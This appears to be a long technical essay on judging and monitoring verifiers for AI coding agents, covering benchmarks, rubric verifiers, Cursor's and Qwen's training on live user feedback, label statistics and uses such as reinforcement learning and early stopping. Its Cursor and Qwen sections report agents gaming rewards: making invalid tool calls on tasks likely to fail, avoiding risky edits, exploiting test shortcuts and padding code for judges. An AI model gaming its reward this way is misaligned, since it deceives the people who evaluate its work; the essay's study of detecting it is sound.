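| Benchmark | Shift it could reveal in a verifier | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest (Jha and colleagues) | Input shift from real prompts and unfamiliar languages | Follow-up messages, unmerged work, anything tests can't check |
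| SWE-TaskFlow (Slinko and colleagues) | Input shift from longer conversations | Reactions to the agent's work, users' own standards |
| Trace2Eval (Shi and colleagues) | Input shift, and some change in meaning | Follow-up messages, some original files |
| SWE-Together (Wu and colleagues) | Input shift, and some change in meaning | Interruptions, direct edits, open-ended requests |
| AgentLens (Podivilov and colleagues) | Effects of the user's manner, and some change in meaning | Actual recorded requests, a validated judge |

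Except for SWE-TaskFlow, which has 700 tasks, these benchmarks have at most 132 tasks each, so they are currently better suited to testing verifiers than to training them. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers an open set of 242 tasks in 14 programming languages. It groups related conversations and commits into a single piece of work, even if the work took several sessions. In the paper's tests, changing only the scaffold moved a model's success rate by up to 8.4 points, which is a reason to test a verifier on more than one scaffold.

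Even 109 tasks can provide a useful test. Wu and colleagues ran seven models twice on each task. If a model succeeds in a share p of its runs and succeeds both times on a share q of tasks, it succeeds exactly once on a share 2(p − q) of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.8, that is 2 × (63% − 52%), or 22%. Across all seven models, this gives about 210 pairs of runs in which the same model succeeded once and failed once on the same task.

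A verifier can't raise its AUC on those pairs by recognizing easy tasks or strong models. With 210 independent pairs, the 95% interval around an AUC near 0.5 would extend about 0.07 either way. The real interval would be wider because the same tasks recur across models. A verifier that fails this test is unlikely to judge production work well, but passing shows only agreement with the rubric, so a test on real outcomes is still needed.

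### Criteria written for each request

A learned verifier applies whatever standard it absorbed in training to every request. An alternative is to write down what this particular change should do before judging it. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have an agent explore the repository and write a list of criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A language model then marks each criterion as met or not, without running any code. The score is

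S = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is the weight of criterion i and s_i is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 otherwise.

The criteria cover the scope of the edit, the requirements in the request, integrity (for example, not weakening the tests) and behaviour when the code runs. A short rubric for the duration bug might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Patch that rewrites the whole module |
|---|---|---|
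| `"1h30"` returns ninety minutes | 3 | Met |
| Existing formats still work | 3 | Met |
| No test is removed or weakened | 2 | Met |
| The edit is confined to the duration pattern | 2 | Not met |

The patch scores 8 out of 10. It would pass every unit test, but the user wanted a change a colleague could review quickly.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified by choosing among 16 attempts per task.

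| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Language model reading the patch alone | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Task-specific rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

With both backbones, the rubrics achieved more than half of the possible improvement over a random choice. Their pooled AUC against the test results was 0.886 on Qwen3-32B's attempts.

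That is higher than SWE-RM's AUCs, but the figures aren't comparable because the agents were different. Stronger models also did the judging here, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing the rubrics and GPT-5 applying them to the work of much smaller models. In production, the agent may be as capable as any model available to judge it, and if the rubric writer misunderstands the request in the same way as the agent, the verifier will approve the mistake.

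Two properties of the method could help it transfer to production. First, the judge sees only the request, the rubric and the patch, so neither an agent's confident account of its own work nor a new scaffold's log format can affect the score. This removes a source of input shift. Second, the rubric can include standards that tests don't check. Patches that passed the tests still lost points for unnecessary edits, which can lead a maintainer to reject working code.

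But those standards come from a language model and can be wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric-based criticisms as useful, mostly because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the request. Even the developers' own fixes sometimes lost points for changing a different part of the code from the one the rubric specified.

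Test results can't show whether the stricter standard is an improvement, because every objection to a passing patch counts as an error. A better evaluation would use patches that passed their tests and that maintainers then judged, as in METR's study. A predictor of test results has an AUC of 0.5 on such patches. If the rubric score does clearly better, it contains information about the maintainers' standard that the tests don't.

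A team could then adjust the rubric to its own users by scoring each of the four kinds of criterion separately and fitting a simple model that predicts acceptance from the four scores. A few hundred labelled sessions might be enough to estimate four weights, though far too few to retrain a large verifier. The fitted weights would also show whether the team's users care about the scope of an edit as much as the rubric implies.

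## Learning from live users and keeping the verifier current

A verifier that judges production work accurately today may misjudge it after the next agent release, because the new agent may write and describe its code differently and users may give it harder work. One response is to learn continuously from what users do. Cursor trains its coding agent this way, and Alibaba's Qwen team trains agents on users' past replies. Both train the agent directly, so neither tests a verifier like OpenHands' critic. But both had to turn users' behaviour into labels, and the problems they met also affect verifiers.

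### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and Composer is the model its maker built for that agent. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November, as Engadget reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Most of Composer's training happens in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. They therefore added a stage that uses real sessions:

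1. Cursor serves a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users and records how they respond.
2. It converts those responses, drawn from billions of tokens of use, into rewards.
3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, a benchmark built from its own engineers' sessions.
5. If there are no significant regressions, it deploys the new version and starts again.

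The cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback is nearly always about the version being trained. If the feedback were about an older version, Cursor would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks discuss the limits of learning from live users. A live request gives the trainer only one attempt, whereas in simulation an agent can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and the trainer can compare the attempts. The model also has to be good already, because people won't use a bad one. Finally, the method depends on quick feedback. Most current interactions provide it within an hour, but Cassano expects it to take longer as agents take on longer tasks.

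Cursor A/B tested the result on Composer 1.5. Agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures without sample sizes, base rates or confidence intervals, and it isn't clear whether they are relative changes or percentage points.

The test may measure the same things as the reward, which is probably a larger problem than chance. Daily Dose of Data Science gives kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups as examples of the signals that Cursor turns into rewards. An improvement on those measures shows that the training worked as intended, but the code may not have got better. As for chance, if 80% of edits persisted before and the change is relative, an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 7,300 independent edits per version, which is not many for a widely used product.

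### Missing labels are not neutral

Jackson and colleagues disclose two faults in the reward. Both arose because some behaviour got no label, and the model learned to produce more of it.

At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which its agent, Composer, made an invalid tool call, such as a command in the wrong format. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1, and the agent fails 80% of the time on some kind of task. An attempt with valid calls then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. Discarded examples have no effect on training, so invalid calls become relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

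The same choice would distort a verifier's data even if no agent were trained on it. If 20 of 100 hard requests succeed and half of the 80 failures contain an invalid call, discarding those 40 failures leaves 20 successes among 60 requests. The success rate then appears to be 33% instead of 20%, and the data contains no examples of a common kind of failure.

The other fault was that part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, so an agent could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never scored it lower than editing. Jackson and colleagues report that the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction, so they changed the reward to stabilize it.

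An agent can also look better in an A/B test by avoiding risky edits. Suppose it edits code for 100 requests. Of these, 70 are easy and 90% of their edits persist, while 30 are risky and 40% persist, so 75% persist overall. If the agent asks a question instead of editing in half the risky cases, 69 of the remaining 85 edits persist, or 81%, although the agent is no better at writing code. Avoiding edits can inflate code survival in the same way, so teams that track it should also report how often the agent edits.

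### Do real users expose bad rewards?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more faults to exploit, because every stage from data collection to the reward formula can contain one, but they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempt to exploit the reward serves as a bug report.

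This is plausible for faults that users can see, such as an agent that keeps asking questions. But Cursor found the editing fault by monitoring the model's behaviour, and its post doesn't credit user complaints. The company later also used automated monitoring tools to diagnose reward hacking on synthetic tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but the dispute is over whether the reward does capture what users want.

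Rewarding user acceptance can also favour work that only looks right. Suppose one way of working leaves an obvious fault in 10 of 100 patches, and users object to all 10. Another leaves a subtle fault in 15 of 100, and users notice 5 within an hour. A reward based on quick objections favours the second, even though it produces more faulty patches. Cursor's published figures are not enough to rule this out. The risk seems real, since agent-written commits in the *SWE-chat* data had both higher survival and more security warnings.

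A team could test for this by sampling edits that users accepted, having engineers review them closely, and checking a month later whether anyone had to repair them. If user acceptance rises from one release to the next but more of the accepted edits need repair within a month, the agent is learning to produce edits that only look correct.

### Extracting labels from users' replies

Section 4 of *The Verification Horizon* describes in more detail how to turn conversations into labels. The Qwen team collected 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. These contain 535,737 rounds, each made up of one user message and the assistant's full response. A language model labels each user reply as a positive, negative or neutral verdict on the previous response.

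The instructions tell the model to record the user's reaction separately from whether that reaction was fair. If the assistant did as it was told and the user still rejected the work, the verdict is negative and a second field marks the rejection as unreasonable. The model must quote the words that support each mark, and it should choose neutral when in doubt.

Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the verdicts were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. People complain when something breaks, but usually move on to the next request when it works. Under the instructions, moving on doesn't count as approval, so most satisfied users are counted as neutral, along with users who expressed no view.

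Even the positive verdicts are a weak sign of good code. In at least four of the eight published examples, the user approves a plan before the assistant has carried it out, for instance by replying "do it". A verifier trained to treat these approvals as successes would learn to recognize plans that users like. The last response in each conversation also gets no reply. These final responses make up nearly a quarter of all responses and come from both finished and abandoned jobs.

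Execution errors made up 56.6% of the negative verdicts, whereas Tang and colleagues found faulty code in 18% of the breakdowns they studied. Part of the difference may come from the Qwen labelling instructions, which put execution errors first, ahead of misunderstandings and omissions, when a complaint fits several categories.

The team reports two checks on quality. Users' verdicts were negative in 60.8% of rounds in failed conversations, compared with 7.6% in successful ones, and the labelling model judged 98.9% of user evaluations to be reasonable. But the same model also supplied the round verdicts and the conversation outcomes, so the consistency of its answers doesn't show that a person would agree with them.

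### The 13.3-point gain

The Qwen team compared three ways of training an agent on these conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every response, including the ones users rejected. Reweighted fine-tuning does the same but weights rejected responses at 0.8 and approved ones at 1.2. Span-KTO makes approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

Span-KTO works on spans, each of which is the agent's response to one user request, much like a segment. For each span it calculates how much likelier the response has become since training began:

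r = Σ_t [ln π(y_t) − ln π_ref(y_t)]

Here π(y_t) is the probability that the model in training gives to token t, given everything before it, and π_ref(y_t) is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. Training then tries to increase

σ(β(r − z)) for an approved span, or σ(β(z − r)) for a rejected one

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), z is a running average of r, and β controls how strongly the model responds. The team's best setting for β was 0.01. If z is 0 and a rejected span has r = 50, its value is σ(−0.5), or 0.38. Lowering r to −50 raises the value to 0.62, so training pushes the model away from that response. The model learns from neutral spans by ordinary imitation.

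Span-KTO scored 28.1% on Aone-bench, a private software engineering benchmark, 13.3 percentage points higher than ordinary fine-tuning (14.8%). The gain was 5.6 points on SWE-bench Verified (54.2% to 59.8%) and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual.

Consistent gains suggest that users' replies contain useful information, but the baseline is easier to beat because it imitates responses that users rejected. In a reweighting test across three SWE-bench versions, removing the rejected responses lowered the average score from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving them a weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4%.

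The comparison also covers only the best checkpoint from each method and omits the model's score before training. If ordinary fine-tuning damaged the model, part of Span-KTO's gain could come from avoiding that damage. Training with the same verdicts randomly shuffled among the spans would show how much of the gain depends on what users wrote. Nobody outside the company can check the result on Aone-bench.

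The Qwen team argues against using such feedback to train a reward model, on the grounds that users' intentions are too varied for a fixed model to capture and a stronger agent will exploit whatever the model misses. But the team doesn't compare Span-KTO with a reward model trained on the same feedback. Cursor, by contrast, derives reward and judge models from Composer 2.5, according to Lee Robinson's 2026 conference talk, *Recursive Model Improvement*. Deriving a new judge from each release keeps it up to date, but the judge may also miss the same errors as the agent.

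### Must verifiers change as agents improve?

The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve, so verifiers have to change with them. Its best evidence comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with unit tests, where the team added a monitor that penalized shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. After each training interval, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

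| Average over three SWE-bench versions | Tests only | Tests and updated monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

Without the monitor, the share of tasks solved honestly fell sharply late in training, even when the test pass rate stayed high. This is good evidence that a fixed set of tests can fail as a reward. It doesn't show that the monitor had to keep changing, because the team compared an updated monitor only with no monitor. A monitor fixed at the start might have done nearly as well. The team also used the monitor to measure how many solutions were honest, so any shortcut it missed would count as honest work. A fair test would train one agent with a fixed monitor and another with an updated one, then have people check both for shortcuts.

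The paper's other experiments had mixed results. When the team trained agents to build web pages, the agents wrote longer code to exploit judges that worked from source code and screenshots. A judge that operated each page in a browser didn't have this problem. This supports using a better verifier, but not necessarily one that keeps changing. Another experiment showed that an update can make a verifier worse. The team revised the instructions for an evaluator that chose between complete code repositories, and its accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.4% over four versions, then fell to 59.6% with the fifth.

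These results mostly concern agents trained against a verifier. If a verifier only scores finished work, training doesn't push the agent to exploit it, and a new agent release may or may not make its scores less accurate. SWE-RM still improved selection by about three points with newer backbones and a different scaffold. The evidence supports testing a verifier after every agent release more strongly than retraining it on a schedule.

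### How an agent update changes the problem

New agent versions now come out every few months. Cursor released Composer in October 2025 and Composer 1.5 the following February, according to *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?* (2026). Composer 2 followed in March and Composer 2.5 in May. By August, Cursor and SpaceX had also released Grok 4.5 and 4.6, as Engadget reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*.

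A model update can change the base rate of success even if users ask for the same things. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives CursorBench scores of 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 61.3% for Composer 2. If production success rose by the same amount and nothing else changed, the odds of success would double. A verifier calibrated on the older model would assign 0.50 to work that now succeeds 67% of the time, though its AUC would stay the same.

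Updates can also change what a trace looks like. During Composer 2's training, the model began to write long reasoning in code comments, and at times used only the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor added rewards to correct such habits. If these habits had reached production, a verifier that relied on calls to the editing tool might have misjudged good work.

Users also change what they ask for. Cursor's engineers increasingly give agents long-running commands, experiment monitoring and data analysis. In the third version of CursorBench, the typical task involves more than twice as many changed lines as in the first. Robinson suggests replacing a test set once models score around 90% on it. A team that does this should run the old and new sets on the same release to tell a change in the verifier from a change in the test.

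### What filtering hides

A team that uses a verifier to discard low-scoring work no longer learns what would have happened to that work. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 patches, of which 600 are good. The team sends users only the patches the verifier accepts. After an agent update, the verifier gets worse, but the success rate of the accepted patches stays the same.

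| | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Success rate of accepted work | Good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 480 | 120 | 80% | 120 |
| After the update | 300 | 75 | 80% | 300 |

The team sees that 80% of accepted patches succeed in both periods. It also sees rejections rise from 400 to 625, but this could just mean that the agent has become worse. The outcome data doesn't show that the verifier now rejects half of the good patches.

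Retraining only on patches the verifier accepted would make the problem harder to correct, because the training data would include no good work that the verifier had wrongly rejected. Measuring AUC on those patches alone doesn't help either. With yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC would be exactly 0.5 because every accepted patch gets a yes.

The team can fix this by letting a random tenth of the rejected patches through. Before the update, this sample has 40 patches, and about 12 succeed. Multiplying by ten gives the correct estimate of 120 wrong rejections, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 180. After the update, about 30 of 62 succeed, which is a clear warning. To estimate AUC for all the work, the team uses the weighted formula for input shift, giving each sampled patch a weight of 10 and each accepted patch a weight of 1. If releasing rejected work is too risky, engineers can judge the sample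 instead, though their verdicts may differ from users'.

Showing the score to users causes a milder version of the same problem. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.95 may look less closely and merge the patch, which makes the verifier appear more accurate than it is. The team should hide the score in a random share of sessions and measure AUC in those sessions.

### A monitoring routine

1. **Draw a random sample before any filtering.** Score every segment in it, and record the score, the agent release, the scaffold version and the verifier version. Include segments with no edits or with invalid tool calls.

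2. **Wait the same length of time for every outcome.** Suppose 60 of 100 pull requests will merge, nearly all within a week, and people will close the other 40, mostly after a month. After one week there might be 55 merges and 5 closures, an apparent success rate of 92%. With a 30-day window, the team should use only segments that are at least 30 days old.

3. **Watch faster signals in the meantime.** A 30-day window can outlast an agent release. User objections, edit rates, the share of segments with labels and the distribution of scores can all warn of a problem within days. None of them can show that the verifier has failed, but a sudden change is a reason to have engineers review some work early.

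4. **Estimate AUC and calibration separately for each agent release.** Cursor's cycle could produce 67 checkpoints in two weeks, far too many to test individually. A team with such an agent should group checkpoints into periods and start a new period after any major change.

5. **Act on triggers chosen in advance.** Different results call for different repairs.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The share of segments with labels changes sharply | Check the labelling before trusting any other measure |
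| Calibration error exceeds the team's limit, but AUC is steady | Recalibrate |
| AUC falls and the 90% interval for the fall excludes zero | Check for truncation and changes in trace format, then confirm the fall on a new sample |
| The new sample confirms the fall | Retrain with labels from the current release |

A standard method of recalibration, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to recent labels:

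new score = σ(a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)))

where s is the old score. With b = 1 and a = 0.69, the odds double, which is the correction needed in the Composer example. As long as b is positive, the order of the scores stays the same, so recalibration can't repair a verifier that no longer separates good work from bad.

After retraining, the team should run the old and new verifiers on the same recent conversations, none of them used in training, and deploy the new verifier only if it does better. Cursor similarly tests each checkpoint before release.

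### How many labels does it take?

OpenHands' best critic had an AUC of 0.69. To check whether a new agent release had lowered that to 0.60, a team would need labelled samples from both before and after the release.

With equal numbers of successes and failures, the Hanley–McNeil standard error is approximately √(V / n), where n is the number of each and V = Q1 + Q2 − 2A². V is 0.138 at an AUC of 0.69 and 0.159 at 0.60. A one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the fall if

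n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.138 + 0.159) / (0.69 − 0.60)² ≈ 226

Each sample therefore needs about 450 labelled segments. Other assumptions give different totals.

| Situation | Labelled segments in each sample |
|---|---|
| Half succeed, all segments independent | 450 |
| Three quarters succeed | 545 |
| Half succeed, with a 1% false-alarm rate | 735 |
| Half succeed, four segments per conversation, ρ = 0.5 | 1,130 |
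| Half succeed, AUC falls only to 0.65 | 2,200 |

The fourth row is the most realistic for data like OpenHands'. Only 3.5% of OpenHands' segments have survival labels, so getting 1,130 labels would take about 32,000 segments per release. A smaller team could instead have engineers judge a random sample with one segment from each conversation, which brings the requirement back to about 450 labels.

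Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that tests once a month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one in a year, even if the verifier never changes. The routine therefore includes a second sample before retraining. With only 100 labels per release, a team could miss a fall in AUC from 0.69 to 0.60 more than half the time, so it should treat an apparently steady AUC as inconclusive.

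## Deciding which uses the scores can support

A verifier whose AUC stays steady across agent releases can still be unfit for a particular use. An AUC of 0.69 may be high enough for picking training examples, where some mistakes among thousands do little harm, but too low for deciding when to interrupt an agent, where a mistake can stop work that would have been finished correctly.

The uses below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. Nearly all the evidence comes from benchmarks, so it is a better guide to what each use requires than to how well any verifier would perform in production.

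### Selecting training data

When a team uses scores to choose fine-tuning data, the verifier only has to select a set that is better on average than the full set. Suppose half the segments are good, and the verifier selects 40% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Two thirds of the selected segments are then good, although the AUC of these yes-or-no choices is only 0.60.

Wang and colleagues tried this with their critic. They fine-tuned an open coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on three sets of 3,673 production segments and ran each version on SWE-bench Verified.

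| Fine-tuning data | Tasks solved out of 500 | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Segments the critic scored highest | 239 | 47.8% |
| Segments whose code all survived | 252 | 50.4% |

The critic's selection beat the random one by eight tasks, which is little evidence that the critic selects better than chance. The standard error of the gap is about √D tasks, where D is the number of tasks that only one of the two agents solved. A gap of eight is therefore significant at the 5% level only if D is 16 or less, which is 3% of the tasks. Two runs of the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave different results on 22% of the tasks in *SWE-Together*, so two separately fine-tuned agents almost certainly differ on more than 3%.

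The survival-filtered set beat the random one by 21 tasks. That difference is statistically significant if D, the number of tasks on which the two sets led to different outcomes, is below about 115, or 23% of the tasks. D is plausibly that low, but Wang and colleagues don't publish it. This calculation also ignores how much the result would vary if they repeated the fine-tuning.

Even if the survival gain is real, it may not come from choosing successful work. Every segment with a survival label contains committed code, while the other two sets came from all segments, including questions and plans. A random sample of segments with survival labels would be a fairer control. About 69% of those segments kept all their code, so the filter might add little. The critic had also trained on nearly all the segments it was choosing from and their known outcomes, so it might choose less well from new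 data.

A team that selects by score should also check that it isn't mostly selecting easy requests. Taking the top-scoring segments within each type of task reduces this problem.

### Early stopping

Early stopping requires more of a verifier, because one score decides whether an attempt goes to the user. Wang and colleagues report that, with a threshold of 0.5 and up to eight attempts, their best rubric-trained critic gained 17.7 percentage points over a random choice on the 148 tasks with mixed outcomes. It used 1.35 attempts on average. They describe this as an 83% reduction in compute relative to making all eight attempts every time, but it is 35% more compute than making one attempt.

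#### Could 0.35 extra attempts do that much?

A random attempt succeeds on 57.8% of these tasks, so a gain of 17.7 points means a success rate of 75.5%. The agent averages 1.35 attempts per task, so it can have made more than one attempt on at most 35% of them. To produce that gain, retrying would have to turn a failure into a success on at least half of those tasks.

Early stopping supposedly gains twice as much as having the same critic choose between two finished attempts, which gains only 8.9 points, and does so with about a third of the extra work. This is possible, but it requires a very good critic. If attempts were independent, the critic would have to accept 97% of successes and only 43% of failures. Those verdicts would have an AUC of 0.77, whereas the critic's published AUC on SWE-bench is 0.62.

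The published recall of 0.98 and precision of 0.70 don't fit either, if they apply at the same threshold. Critics that accept almost everything have a precision of 0.69 in this test, so about 69% of the scored runs must have succeeded. A critic with the published recall and precision would therefore accept about 93% of failures and 98% of successes. It would reject only 4% of first attempts on the mixed-outcome tasks and gain less than 3 points.

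The recall figures probably come from a different threshold. The benchmark-only critic's average of 5.12 attempts also suggests this, because a critic that accepted nearly every success would have stopped after about 4.5 attempts on average, even if only one of the eight attempts at each task was good.

#### A likely error in the baseline

The benchmark-only critic's gain of 12.9 points is the hardest figure to believe, because the same critic does 8.6 points worse than random when choosing between two attempts. The unstated rule for what happens when no attempt passes might explain this gain. It can't explain the rubric critic's gain, because that critic's sequences averaged 1.35 attempts, so at most 5% of them could have reached the eighth attempt.

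The published early-stopping figures can't be reconciled with the critics' other results. A mix-up between two baselines would explain most of the conflict. A random attempt succeeds on 57.8% of the 148 mixed-outcome tasks, but on 73.1% of what appear to be all 500. If the team measured early stopping on all 500 tasks and then subtracted the lower baseline, every critic's reported gain would be 15.3 points too high.

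The table shows the result after subtracting those 15.3 points and dividing by 148/500, because no critic can change the outcome on the other 352 tasks. It compares this result with each critic's gain from choosing between two attempts.

| Critic | Attempts | Published gain | Minus 15.3 | Equivalent on mixed tasks | Gain from best of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 5.12 | +12.9 | −2.4 | −8.1 | −8.6 |
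| Merge, no rubric features | 4.13 | +13.7 | −1.6 | −5.4 | +0.7 |
| Merge, rubric features | 1.44 | +18.4 | +3.1 | +10.5 | +9.0 |
| Survival, no rubric features | 1.76 | +19.1 | +3.8 | +12.8 | +7.5 |
| Rubric features, survival as a number | 4.80 | +12.8 | −2.5 | −8.4 | −4.2 |
| Rubric features, half must remain | 1.48 | +18.4 | +3.1 | +10.5 | +9.1 |
| Rubric features, all must remain | 1.35 | +17.7 | +2.4 | +8.1 | +8.9 |

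The last two columns now have the same sign for six of the seven critics, and the exception has a best-of-two gain close to zero. This is an inference from the published tables, and only OpenHands can confirm it. If it's right, the best rubric critic raised the solve rate by 2.4 points on the whole benchmark, with about a third more attempts. Some of that gain could come from the critic scoring Opus's attempts above Sonnet's, as seems to have happened with its best-of-eight result.

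A team can test early stopping with little compute by replaying recorded attempts in random order. It should run the replay with its own backbone model and planned threshold, and count the cost from one attempt upwards. It should also decide in advance what to submit if no attempt passes.

### Reinforcement learning

Best-of-N selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas in reinforcement learning every score affects what the agent learns. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task, two good and two bad, and two verifiers score them.

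| Attempt | Verifier 1 | Minus its average | Verifier 2 | Minus its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.90 | +0.275 |
| Good | 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.30 | −0.325 |
| Bad | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.70 | +0.075 |
| Bad | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.025 |

Both verifiers would choose the same good attempt. But common training methods make attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. With the second verifier, the agent learns to avoid one good attempt and repeat one bad one.

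Shum and colleagues found that the two early verifiers, whose best-of-N gains were almost equal (4.7 and 4.5 points), had different effects when used to train an agent. The weaker verifier's AUC was 0.095 lower, and its calibration error was about three times as high. An agent trained with the better verifier improved steadily, while training with the weaker one became unstable and eventually collapsed.

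This is good evidence that selection results alone can't qualify a verifier for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether poor ranking or poor calibration caused the collapse. The two verifiers were also trained on different data, though each had 20,000 examples. The better one's examples came from several agents and task sources, with two successes for every failure. The weaker one's examples all came from Claude's attempts at SWE-rebench tasks, with one success for every four failures. The agent in training was a Qwen model, so the weaker verifier may simply have been scoring work unlike its training examples.

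Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for calibration. If a verifier's scores equal the true chances of success, then training on the scores pushes the agent in the same direction, on average, as training on the true outcomes. This is correct for the simple method they analyse, which uses each raw score as the reward, but they train with GSPO, which subtracts the group average from each score. Adding 0.1 to all four scores from either verifier in the table would therefore not change what the agent learns, even though the same shift would worsen a well-calibrated verifier's calibration error. Calibration errors matter here mainly when they differ between attempts at the same task.

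Repeating the training with a recalibrated version of the weaker verifier would help separate the two causes, because recalibration doesn't change the verifier's ranking. If training still collapsed, poor ranking would be the more likely cause.

#### Combining the verifier with tests

Shum and colleagues then used the trained SWE-RM as part of a reward. They added its score to 1 if the tests passed, to 0 if the agent finished but failed them, and to −0.5 if it didn't finish. A passing attempt never gets a lower reward than a failing one, so the verifier mostly ranks attempts that had the same test result.

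The agent trained on this combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. This 15-task difference is statistically significant only if the two agents got different results on fewer than about 60 tasks. The agent trained on the combined reward also did better on other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
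|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The combined reward did best on all four, beating tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points. This makes it more likely that the agent trained on it really is better, but a second training run could give a different result.

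The poorly calibrated verifier hurt performance far more than SWE-RM improved it. But it also had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM, so these results can't show that poor calibration alone caused the harm.

For production work without tests, the most relevant row is SWE-RM alone, which roughly matched the tests. But SWE-RM was trained to predict test results, and the agents trained with it were also evaluated with tests. Nobody appears to have trained an agent against a verifier of production outcomes and then checked the result with users. Wang and colleagues suggest using their critic as a reward model, but their experiments don't include reinforcement learning. With a production AUC of 0.69, the critic would score the failure above the success in about 31% of success–failure pairs, and training would reward the agent for exploiting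 any consistent mistake.

### Interrupting a running agent

A verifier can also monitor an agent as it works and interrupt it when failure looks likely. This is risky even when the predictions are accurate, because an interruption can ruin a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that predicted failure with an AUC of 0.94. When it interrupted agents answering questions, one model's success rate fell from 64% to 38%, while another's barely changed.

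#### The break-even point

Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone. Let r be the share of those failures that the interruptions turn into successes, and d the share of successes they turn into failures. The change in the success rate is

change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × (r + d) is greater than d, which gives the condition

p > d / (r + d)

In one run of 100 questions, an agent using the model Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 58 without interruptions. With interruptions, it recovered 7 of its 42 failures (r = 17%) and lost 11 of its 58 successes (d = 19%). At these rates, interrupting would raise the success rate only if the agent failed more than 19 / (17 + 19) = 53% of the time without interruptions. It failed only 42% of the time, so interrupting lowered its success rate by 4 points.

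The condition always gives the right answer for the data that supplied r and d, because it only rearranges the same arithmetic. It predicts something new only when a team measures the two rates on one set of tasks and applies them to another. The team also has to count tasks, not individual interruptions. Vasudev and colleagues publish combined counts for another model, GLM-4.7, of 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would imply a large gain. But no form of interruption improved that model on either of the two benchmarks, so the counts probably refer to something other than tasks.

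#### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the recovery and disruption rates in a small pilot before switching interruptions on. They ran one on 50 simulated household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark, where Qwen-3-8B fails about 89% of the time. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so the break-even point was 56 / (12 + 56) = 82%. The failure rate was above that, which implied that interruptions would help.

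In the full test of 202 tasks, adding a warning to the agent's context raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Undoing the agent's last action and letting it try again raised the rate by 4.7 points in the pilot but by at most 2.1 points in the full test.

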